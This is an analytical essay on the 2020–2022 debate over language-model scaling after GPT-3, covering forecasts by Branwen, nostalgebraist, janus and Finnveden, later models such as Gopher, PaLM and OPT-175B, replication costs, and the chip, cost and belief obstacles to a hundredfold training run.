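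Experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, supported the complaint about prompts. When GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. Examples helped by making the request clear, and more of them added nothing once the prompt was clear enough. At least for translation, then, few-shot learning was not the new ability that Branwen's reply depended on.

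### Fewer mistakes or new abilities

nost thought that scale mostly "de-noises" a model, making existing abilities more reliable without adding fundamentally new ones. This was partly a personal impression. nost ran a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, had moved it in steps from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion, and had read tens of thousands of samples. No step had brought a skill that nost could name. The larger models simply wrote for longer before they stopped making sense.

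In one sample, GPT-3 began with a nearly exact copy of the Wikipedia article on a Harry Potter film. It then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and ended with a cheerful film review. Branwen had measured progress by the number of samples needed to find a good one, which fell from 50–100 poems with GPT-2 to about 5 with GPT-3. nost objected that this counts failures without distinguishing between kinds of failure. A student who understands half the course can get the same mark as one who makes mistakes at random.

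nost also had a mathematical reason to expect gradual improvement. Because the loss on a token is −ln *p*, raising the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.2 saves 0.69 nats, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 saves only 0.12. Training therefore favours a model's worst predictions, and nost concluded that models become passable at nearly everything while still small and then improve everywhere at once. That is at odds with Branwen's sudden switch from memorising to a general method.

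Some apparent jumps in ability came from how the models were tested. OpenAI had reported that models with about 100 million parameters gave George Washington as every American president, and that it took about 3 billion parameters to get the order right. When nost gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at the full ranking of guesses for each next name, the smaller models often had the right name in their top ten. A test that counted only the first guess had missed this. In July 2021, arithmetic was the only real jump nost knew of. In November, nost added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of new tasks, included two more, at around 100 billion parameters.

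janus offered a reason why gradual improvement could still have sudden effects. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.003% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A model could therefore go from useless to dependable on long tasks while its accuracy on each token rose only slightly. nost had not considered this argument and thought it might explain the jump in arithmetic, but pointed out that ordinary writing is also a long series of steps and had improved smoothly. The argument makes "de-noising" much less disappointing than nost had made it sound.

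The two also disagreed about memorisation. In an experiment janus described, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. janus thought GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always do it. nost suspected that it was averaging over compressed memories of many programming tutorials, which would explain why the wording mattered so much. The scores fit both explanations. If nost was right, part of what looked like a general method was effective memorising, contrary to Branwen's account.

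### Finnveden's forecast from benchmark scores

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), turned the question into a forecast. Finnveden took the few-shot scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, sorted them into 11 categories and put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (best possible accuracy − chance)

A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means the best achievable result, which Finnveden set at about 5% above human performance where a human score was available.

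Finnveden then plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Plotting them against parameter count would have understated the benefit of larger models. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the scaling laws of the time was more than the small ones needed, so the small ones scored well for their size. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and preferred the S-curves as a central guess because progress usually slows near the maximum score.

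The last step was to convert loss into training compute. Since Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws conflict at large scales, Finnveden used their formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), assumed that very large models would be trained on their text only once, and calculated compute as 6ND.

Most categories had improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. Arithmetic and unscrambling words had stayed flat and then risen steeply. Finnveden thought this was because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has found the trick. ANLI had barely begun to improve. The broad pattern made Finnveden think it less likely that scale alone would bring big surprises across many tasks.

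Near-best scores on these benchmarks seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even with problems such as a shortage of text, better algorithms might lower that cost to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might lower it further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

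Finnveden's forecast assumes that models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more text. Comparing the eight GPT-3 models could not test this, because all eight were trained on the same amount of text. nost's complaint about prompts also applies, since the extrapolated scores were obtained with prompts. But Finnveden only had to assume that the relationship between loss and scores would continue, not explain it.

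Finnveden cautioned that a model can pass a benchmark by exploiting statistical quirks in its questions, and that none of these benchmarks directly tests long-term planning or the invention of scientific ideas. Finnveden still expected a single model with near-best scores to be more than good enough to automate much customer service, scheduling and research assistance, though probably not most economic activity.

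### What larger models could confirm or refute

Branwen predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful, and that models would solve many benchmarks, including Winogrande, by 10 trillion parameters. Branwen also estimated, while calling the extrapolation irresponsible, that matching human prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That figure assumes GPT-3 had twice the error of a person, which the 2022 comparison leaves little reason to believe. As for which abilities would appear, Branwen said "I don't know". This makes the thesis harder to refute, since almost any new skill could count in its favour.

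Finnveden's forecast is easier to check, because anyone who knows a later model's training compute and few-shot scores can compare them with the S-curves. If a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute got near-best scores on all the benchmarks, the curves would be too low. Sudden jumps in scores on several more tasks, like the one on arithmetic, would count against the expectation of steady progress.

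nost made the most specific predictions about abilities. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would probably automate every routine language task that one could almost imagine automating with GPT-3, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, while remaining weak at it compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it. As for GPT-4, nost expected that Dumbledore would still die and come back to life in its stories, only "a little less often".

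## The models that followed GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

Testing those forecasts required a model much larger than GPT-3. Over the next two years, laboratories in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea, Israel and France trained at least ten dense models. Most were about GPT-3's size, and the largest had about three times as many parameters. Ben Cottier described them in detail in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study he wrote in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on the risks of AI.

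The table lists ten of the models in order of publication. Developers count training compute in different ways, so the table uses the formula 6ND wherever they disclosed both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

| Model | Developer | Trained | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
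| GPT-3 | OpenAI | by May 2020 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | by April 2021 | April 2021 | 207 billion | about 40 billion (uncertain) | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.16 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | from October 2020 at the earliest | May 2021 | 204 billion | uncertain | about 5 × 10²³ | about 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
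| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 2021 | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2021 | December 2021 | 260 billion | uncertain | similar to GPT-3's | about 1 |
| PaLM | Google | late 2021 (estimate) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 |
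| OPT-175B | Meta | finished January 2022 | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | March–July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | May–July 2022 | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.0 |

PaLM was the largest dense model of the period by every measure in the table, but it used only about eight times GPT-3's training compute. That ratio is the product of 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the training tokens. Epoch AI also puts PaLM's training compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

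PaLM used eight times the compute of GPT-3, which made it a weak test of the scaling hypothesis. On the curve from the GPT-3 paper, that increase should lower the loss by about 10%, from 1.73 to 1.57 nats per token, while a hundredfold increase should lower it by about 20%, to 1.39. PaLM could therefore show whether the trend continued a little further, but not what a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have been like.

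GPT-3's own step in compute had not been much bigger, though. It used about 9.5 times as much compute as T5-11B, Google's model from the year before. GPT-3 was famous for having 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but GPT-2 was by then no longer the largest dense model. The industry took almost two years to make another jump in compute of nearly the same size.

Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG had almost as many parameters as Google's PaLM but trained on fewer tokens than GPT-3, so it used only 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that so many parameters were awkward to handle because training took 20 bytes of memory for each one. Those bytes held the parameter itself and the running values that the training program needs to adjust it. The total came to over 10 terabytes, and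 they had to spread each copy of the model over 280 NVIDIA A100 chips. They thought the best clusters already had enough computing power to train models with trillions of parameters, if the software could use it efficiently.

The table lists less training compute for Gopher than its developers reported. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, gave a figure of 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP, twice GPT-3's. To save memory, their training program discarded many of the values it computed in the forward pass and recomputed them during the backward pass. This added about a third to the work without training the model any further. The usual figure for GPT-3 leaves out any such repetition, so on a like-for-like basis Gopher used 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3.

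### PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA

The Chinese model PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but probably used far less compute. Cottier took its token count, about 40 billion, from a graph of its training, and that count puts the model at a sixth of GPT-3's compute. However, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) also gives a training schedule that implies 409 billion tokens, which would put the model at 1.6 times GPT-3's compute. The schedule has 130,000 steps with 2,048 passages each and another 130,000 with 1,024, and every passage is 1,024 tokens long.

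The model's results fit the lower number better. Zeng and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 88 billion tokens, according to its own schedule. The full PanGu-α reached a perplexity of 15.59 on held-out text, against 17.69 for the smaller model, so its loss was only 4% lower. A model with 16 times the parameters and almost five times the text should have improved much more. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter law predicts a 19% lower loss from the extra parameters alone. Zeng and colleagues called their models "under-trained", and a Korean team that wrote about PanGu-α in September 2021 said the full model was still being trained. The developers may have published before completing the full model's planned schedule.

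That Korean team worked at Naver, an internet company that announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. Naver said the model had 204 billion parameters, but *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes only versions with up to 82 billion. Estimates of the full model's training compute differ by more than a factor of ten. One database lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without a source, while two rough calculations give 6 or 7 × 10²³. Cottier settled on 5 × 10²³ and was only 50% confident that the model was at least as capable as GPT-3. Naver trained the better-documented 82-billion-parameter version on up to 300 billion tokens, which takes about half of GPT-3's compute.

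Nostalgebraist and dxu disagreed about whether abilities jumped somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues had tested no model in that range, which is partly why Kim and colleagues trained two, with 39 and 82 billion. On all six of their Korean tasks, scores rose gently as the models grew from 13 to 39 to 82 billion parameters. In sorting news headlines by topic, for example, scores went from 67.9 to 71.4 to 72.7. This supports nostalgebraist's expectation of gradual change, though none of the six tasks was arithmetic, where GPT-3's clearest jump had occurred.

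Both teams mainly wanted GPT-3's abilities in another language, rather than to find out what a much larger model could do. Zeng and colleagues wanted a Chinese model for public research, noting that OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mostly on English. Kim and colleagues reported that Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text. A model of about the same size as GPT-3 was the natural choice for this goal.

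### Models with trillions of parameters

A ranking by total parameters looks different. Google's Switch Transformer passed a trillion parameters in January 2021. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. In October researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba presented M6-10T, which had 10 trillion, or 57 times as many as GPT-3.

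All three were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Rae and colleagues remarked that such designs had reached trillions of parameters on "more modest compute budgets" than dense models. M6-10T shows how modest. Alibaba's researchers reported that they trained it on 512 GPUs in 10 days. The A100 was NVIDIA's fastest chip for this work at the time, with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even if Alibaba had used only A100s and run them at peak speed throughout, the total would have been

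512 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 864,000 seconds = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is less than half of GPT-3's training compute. The true figure must have been lower, since real training never reaches peak speed. Smith and colleagues ran their own A100s at between 36% and 40% of peak.

The scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more compute. M6-10T was trained with less compute than GPT-3, so its results cannot test that prediction. This is the main reason not to treat it as the larger successor people were waiting for. Wu Dao 2.0 cannot be compared with GPT-3 on compute, because its developers announced it without giving its training compute.

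Some writers have gone further and denied that these were truly large models. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, calls mixture-of-experts models "effectively several smaller specialized models stitched together", with each query going to the most suitable one. But the Switch Transformer's router picks an expert for each token, not each query, and does so again in every layer that has experts, so this description is too simple. Smith and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it was unclear whether such models would use their parameters as effectively as dense models or generalise as well. They had an interest in the answer because they were presenting the largest dense model of the time.

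Google's researchers had suggested that total parameters might matter independently of compute. If that effect were strong enough to make up for the lack of compute, M6-10T should have been far more capable than GPT-3, but Alibaba reported no such result.

### How long it took to match GPT-3

Cottier studied how quickly other developers could acquire a model comparable to GPT-3. The study defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense network trained to predict text, with at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute (about a third of GPT-3's) and enough training data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. Cottier admitted that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, because a developer can waste any amount of it.

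A search up to September 2022 found 13 models that met the definition, including GPT-3. Cottier studied nine models in detail. Seven were GPT-3-like, and the other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, fell short. GPT-NeoX-20B came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that had set out to copy GPT-3. The collective reached 20 billion parameters and about 30% of GPT-3's compute, using chips that a cloud company lent it for free.

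Rethink Priorities gives two main dates:

- After seven months, in December 2020, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher.
- After 23 months, in May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 on purpose.

Cottier measured the two periods to different events, the end of training for Gopher and publication for OPT-175B. Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper came out, and DeepMind published Gopher a little over 18 months after that paper. The two models were therefore 12 months apart by training completion date and less than five months apart by publication date.

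Cottier distinguished replication from incremental research. Replication meant training a new model from scratch with an identical architecture and scoring within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Incremental research meant making a fairly small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better result. DeepMind's Gopher is an example of incremental research. It kept GPT-3's general design and number of training tokens, but had 60% more parameters, a different training dataset and a different way of encoding each token's position.

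Before OPT-175B, incremental research produced nine GPT-3-like models, including Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM. Replication was slow partly because few developers wanted an exact copy. Companies that could afford to train such a model usually preferred to change the language, the training text or the size. Only Meta and EleutherAI clearly aimed to reproduce GPT-3 itself, and Meta did so to give outside researchers a model they could download. None of the nine earlier models had parameters that were widely available for download.

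The 23-month figure also depends on the 2% threshold. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, so it only just passed and would have failed with a 1% threshold. Cottier called the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta's researchers described OPT-175B's performance as comparable to GPT-3's.

### What GPT-3 and its replica cost

Matching GPT-3 became much cheaper over those two years. These are Cottier's estimates, with the ranges that Cottier thought 90% likely to contain the true figure:

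| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Training GPT-3 cost seven times as much as the final run of OPT-175B, according to the central estimates. The range for GPT-3 is wide, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 2 to about 20. Most of Meta's saving came from hardware. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100 chips, while Meta used A100s, which could do up to six times as much work for the money. Meta could also build on software that NVIDIA had released for splitting a large model across many chips.

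The second row is less certain than the first. Cottier scaled up the cost of the final run to allow for experiments and failed runs, relying on intuition and one expert's opinion. Neither row includes salaries.

Even at the lower price, few developers produced such models. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with a serious machine-learning effort and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. Cottier thought that the cost of compute and a shortage of expertise had slowed most developers, but that DeepMind and Google had mainly been unconvinced that scaling would be worthwhile.

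### Gopher's unpublished year

When Branwen searched for rivals to GPT-3 in October 2020 and found none, DeepMind was about to start training one. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher for 920 hours, a little over five weeks, in November and December. They published nothing about it for another year.

Outsiders who followed the field through its publications therefore didn't know that DeepMind had been the first to train a dense model larger than GPT-3, within months of GPT-3 itself. The first larger dense model they saw was PanGu-α, in April 2021. By the time DeepMind presented its model, Gopher, Microsoft and NVIDIA had already announced one with almost twice as many parameters, so DeepMind looked like a late follower.

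The silence also affected how people judged DeepMind's intentions. In 2020 Branwen said that DeepMind believed the weak scaling hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence needs new algorithms as well as size. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, later told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, when he arrived from OpenAI, and that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push". DeepMind was investing in large language models well before outsiders could have known, but this does not prove that it believed the strong version. Irving said the early work was meant to serve research on communicating with AI systems and making them safe.

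Evidence about the limits of scale was also withheld, including Rae and colleagues' finding that larger models improved less at logic and mathematics than at reading comprehension. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier, and believed it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. OpenAI had also held back the GPT-3 paper, by about four months on Cottier's estimate.

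DeepMind had hidden Gopher, which is a reason to distrust any claim from 2021 that a laboratory was not working on larger models. But Gopher used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, and nothing published since has revealed a much bigger model from those years. *Compute-intensive models*, a database of the largest known training runs, lists no model that appeared before GPT-4 in March 2023 and used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times GPT-3's compute.

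## Why no laboratory quickly trained a model a hundred times larger

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. That same year, Branwen thought in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that few organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. Both thought the companies could afford such projects, but they disagreed about whether anyone in charge would want to pursue them.

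Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could build a very powerful AI system but don't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When someone finally builds it, the system is far more capable than anyone expected. Branwen traced a related idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that AI research would have to wait for cheap computing power, because owners of supercomputers would keep them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. Computing power can therefore exist for years before anyone uses it for AI.

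Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for compute and perhaps another $10 million for salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger would be about 1% of that. A commenter asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back. Jones agreed, but thought a company would be mad not to bet $1 billion on the other 70% for the chance to be first with a technology worth $1 trillion.

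### The obstacles Jones considered

Jones also listed what might get in the way.

| Possible obstacle | Jones's reasoning | How serious Jones thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | The published laws should break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days | Unsure |
| Length of text read at once | GPT-3 reads 2,048 tokens at a time, and the cost of reading more rises with the square of the length | Solvable, but perhaps not within months |
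| Training text | A model 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, but the world's 130 million books alone hold more words than that | Probably not serious |
| Networking | Connecting 500,000 chips is far harder than connecting 500 | Possibly serious, and testing a solution might take more than months |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 used about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so several hundredfold projects could use up the supply | Hard to fix within months |
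| Competition | Many similar models would drive profits towards zero, and trained models have no protection like a drug patent | Not serious at first |
| Running costs | A model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 per page of output | Probably not serious |

By Jones's own account, three of the seven obstacles might take longer than a few months to overcome. The list supported the timeline less well than the claim that companies could afford a much larger model.

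Nine months later, Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. Google's PaLM came closest 21 months after the original post, with eight times GPT-3's compute.

Jones thought one of his mistakes had been to assume that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed in the overhang, but persuading the people with the budgets had been "much harder than I thought". He said he was not unhappy about this.

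Branwen reached a similar view in mid-2021, in a comment on the LessWrong post *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near*. Branwen wrote that there had been "some imitation and catchup", but that nobody had built a model much bigger than GPT-3. Branwen blamed a lack of belief in scaling at the companies that could have built one, and accused OpenAI of complacency as it became a software business.

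In the same comment, Branwen made the overhang idea more specific. GPT-3 had reached the limit of what a company could buy with an ordinary computer-science research budget. Going much further would cost far more, though still little by the standards of other industries. Branwen compared the sum to a tenth of the cost of a failed drug for erectile dysfunction.

### What a hundredfold run would have cost

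A hundred times GPT-3's training compute is 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the peak speed of an A100 is 312 teraflop/s, or 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, estimated that large training runs reach 40% to 60% of the peak, and that renting an A100 in a large cluster cost about $1.50 an hour. At 40%, one chip does

0.40 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 3,600 = 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour.

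The whole run would therefore take

(3.15 × 10²⁵) / (4.5 × 10¹⁷) = 70 million chip-hours,

which would cost about $105 million. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days. At 60% of peak speed, the cost falls to $70 million and the time to 195 days.

These figures hold only if nothing goes wrong. The rental price is also for clusters of 256 chips in early 2023, when the A100 was almost three years old. Another way to estimate the cost is to take Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3, and multiply them by a hundred.

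| Starting point | Final training run × 100 | All compute × 100, including experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, on the older V100 chips | $1.2 billion | $4.9 billion |
| OPT-175B, on A100 chips | $170 million | $600 million |

The right-hand column is probably too high, because a developer can run many experiments on small models and would not need a hundred times as many. Even so, Jones's guess of $1 billion was reasonable for 2020. By 2022 the same training run would have cost a few hundred million dollars at most.

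Patel estimated that a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, assuming much more training text than GPT-3 had, and considered it feasible for companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Google. The "brick wall" in the title of his article comes at around 10 trillion parameters, where he estimated a cost of $30 billion and a training time of over two years on a million A100s.

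Even a company that could afford the run could have good reason to wait, because the final run would have cost about a billion dollars less on A100s than on V100s. A company that went first in 2020 would have needed to earn at least that much from its lead, and Jones had pointed out that nothing would stop rivals from building similar models. A company could also let someone else prove that the larger model was useful, then build its own for much less. Jones's bet on the 70% chance left out this option because it treated the choice as now or never.

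Although the companies had plenty of money, getting approval to spend it was also an obstacle. A commenter on Jones's post wondered how many people at Google could sign off on $15 million, and whether any of them saw a large enough market for GPT-3. By May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen expected $10 million for a single training run to become a routine expense. PaLM's compute would have cost about $8 million at Patel's hourly rate and 40% of peak speed, which is consistent with that expectation. But a run costing $105 million or more was a decision for the head of the company, whom the research department would have to persuade.

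### Chips and networking

Jones's timeline was unrealistic even for a company whose leaders had already agreed to pay. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which have a peak speed of 125 teraflop/s. At 40% of that speed, a training run a hundred times larger would take 175 million chip-hours, or two years on 10,000 chips. To finish in three months, a company would have needed about 81,000 V100s. By Jones's rough figures, NVIDIA's data-centre sales were equivalent to about 50,000 V100s a quarter, so this one project would have taken more than three months of those sales.

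The A100, which NVIDIA announced in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, cut the number of chips needed for a three-month run to about 32,000. But the A100 was hard to get. In May 2022, Branwen complained that the chip shortage "grinds on", that many people had never got an A100, and that V100s were still in heavy use. A shortage of chips also held back EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3.

The shortage explains Google's decisions less well, because Google designs its own chips. According to Patel, it trained PaLM on 6,144 of them and used 46% of their peak speed for the calculations that training strictly requires. That was about as efficient as runs on far fewer chips, so by late 2021 networking was no longer a serious obstacle for a cluster of that size. But a hundredfold run would have occupied the whole cluster for more than 12 times as long as PaLM did.

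Fitting the model into memory would have been harder. Under the scaling advice of 2020, the model would have had about 5 trillion parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA had to spread each copy of their 530-billion-parameter model over 280 A100s. At that ratio, each copy of the larger model would have needed about 2,600, so a cluster of 10,000 chips could have held only three copies.

The limits of chips and networking are enough to explain why nobody finished a hundredfold training run in 2020 or early 2021, but not why no company is known to have started building a cluster for one in those years.

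### Skill, text and running costs

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities ranks a shortage of expertise as the second-largest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, after access to compute. He estimated that the core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Skilled people also save compute because they use chips more efficiently and have fewer failed runs. Cottier thought that one of the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, while a small team with less experience would have needed about $10 million.

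OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3, so other developers had to write their own. In April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, NVIDIA researchers met much of this need with a paper on how to divide a model with up to trillions of parameters among thousands of chips, and with free software to do it. The lack of free software probably mattered much less to large companies than to volunteers. Cottier guessed that it delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks.

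Even after training a model of GPT-3's size, a laboratory would still have faced some difficulties in training a much larger one. A commenter on Jones's post suggested that researchers might only learn how to train a trillion-parameter model after training one with 100 billion. A researcher who trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that a developer needs enough compute to train the model several times, since the first attempt will probably fail. A failed attempt might waste a few million dollars on a model like GPT-3 but could waste a hundred million on a run a hundred times larger, which is a good reason to approach that size in steps.

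Text was not an obstacle at the time. Cottier estimated that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, while compute for a typical project of this kind cost about 31 times as much. Jones's figure of 10 trillion tokens was for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, and it assumed that text should grow with the square root of compute. The advice from Kaplan and colleagues called for much less, about 2 trillion tokens for that model and 1 trillion for one with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, more than three-quarters of the latter amount. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that such a model should have more text, but laboratories planning a run in 2020 or 2021 did not know that.

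The cost of running the finished model worried some companies more than others. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could produce 500 pages for a dollar and that a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page. The second figure multiplies the running cost by 1,000, but the cost per page depends on the number of parameters, not on training compute. A model with 5 trillion parameters has 29 times as many as GPT-3, so a page would cost about 6 cents.

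A cost of 6 cents a page would be negligible for a law firm but significant for a free search engine that answers billions of queries. The model would also need at least 125 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store its parameters at two bytes apiece, while GPT-3 needs five. These costs may have mattered to Google, whose main products are free.

Running costs would not have stopped a company that could charge its users. For GPT-3, they were small compared with development costs. Cottier estimated that the largest deployment worth attempting would cost about $2.6 million in compute, or 20% of the cost of developing such a model, with a plausible range of 10% to 68%. He found that generating 150 million words cost about $240 on rented chips with BLOOM, a free model of similar size, and $4,000 through OpenAI's paid service.

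### Whether the laboratories believed in scaling

The remaining obstacle was unwillingness to try. In 2020 Branwen described Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group, as too practical and short-term for expensive, speculative projects. Branwen thought it would build mixture-of-experts models mostly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate. Branwen thought DeepMind was looking for the right algorithms and had no reason to hurry because Google funded it. Branwen dismissed Facebook's AI laboratory as uninterested and found Chinese companies hard to judge.

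According to Branwen, OpenAI made a start-up's bet on scaling, an idea its rivals rejected, because it lacked DeepMind's funding and staff and could not win any other way. If scaling had failed, OpenAI would have been an also-ran anyway. Its rivals could copy the method at any time, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Cottier's findings partly support this. Compute was the main obstacle for developers in general, but Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had enough chips, engineers and text, and lacked only an understanding of how useful models like GPT-3 were and how predictably scaling improved them. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that she did not know whether doing so would have been a priority.

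In a later part of the study, Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, also tried to measure how far ahead of its time GPT-3 was. He combined three estimates of how many months later a model with its training compute would otherwise have appeared:

| Basis of the estimate | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models that use ten times the average | 2 | 50% |
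| A remark by a researcher who had trained large models | 12 | 20% |

GPT-3 came 11 months early on the weighted average of the estimates, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. This average is fragile because half the weight rests on a method that makes GPT-3 only two months early, and another fifth rests on an offhand remark. Cottier thought the most likely reason for the lead was that OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute, and that this willingness mattered more than its ability to pay.

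Cottier's ranking concerns what stopped developers from matching GPT-3, a slightly different question from the one Jones and Branwen disagreed about. His conclusion that compute was the main obstacle therefore mostly reflects universities, volunteers and small companies, none of which could have paid for a model a hundred times larger. The relevant developers for a hundredfold run are the few that could have, and for two of them he found that the missing factor was belief.

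But disbelief in scaling became a weaker explanation over time. DeepMind was training Gopher by the end of 2020. About two years after Jones's post, Branwen wrote in a reply under it that DeepMind and Google had both "moved enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Neither had yet trained a model with even ten times GPT-3's compute, and Branwen now thought management was probably the bigger problem at both.

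A laboratory could believe that larger models are better and still doubt that a hundredfold increase was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The published scaling laws gave some reason for doubt, since their predictions would contradict each other well before a run of that size. One commenter on Jones's post replied that the contradiction might come as late as a million petaflop/s-days, and that training GPT-3 on longer passages than those in the original experiments had probably postponed it. That was plausible, but nobody had shown it. In 2021, nost raised the further doubt that loss would keep falling without making the models smart in any new way. A research director could have hesitated for good reasons, though Branwen tended to treat such hesitation as cowardice or wounded pride.

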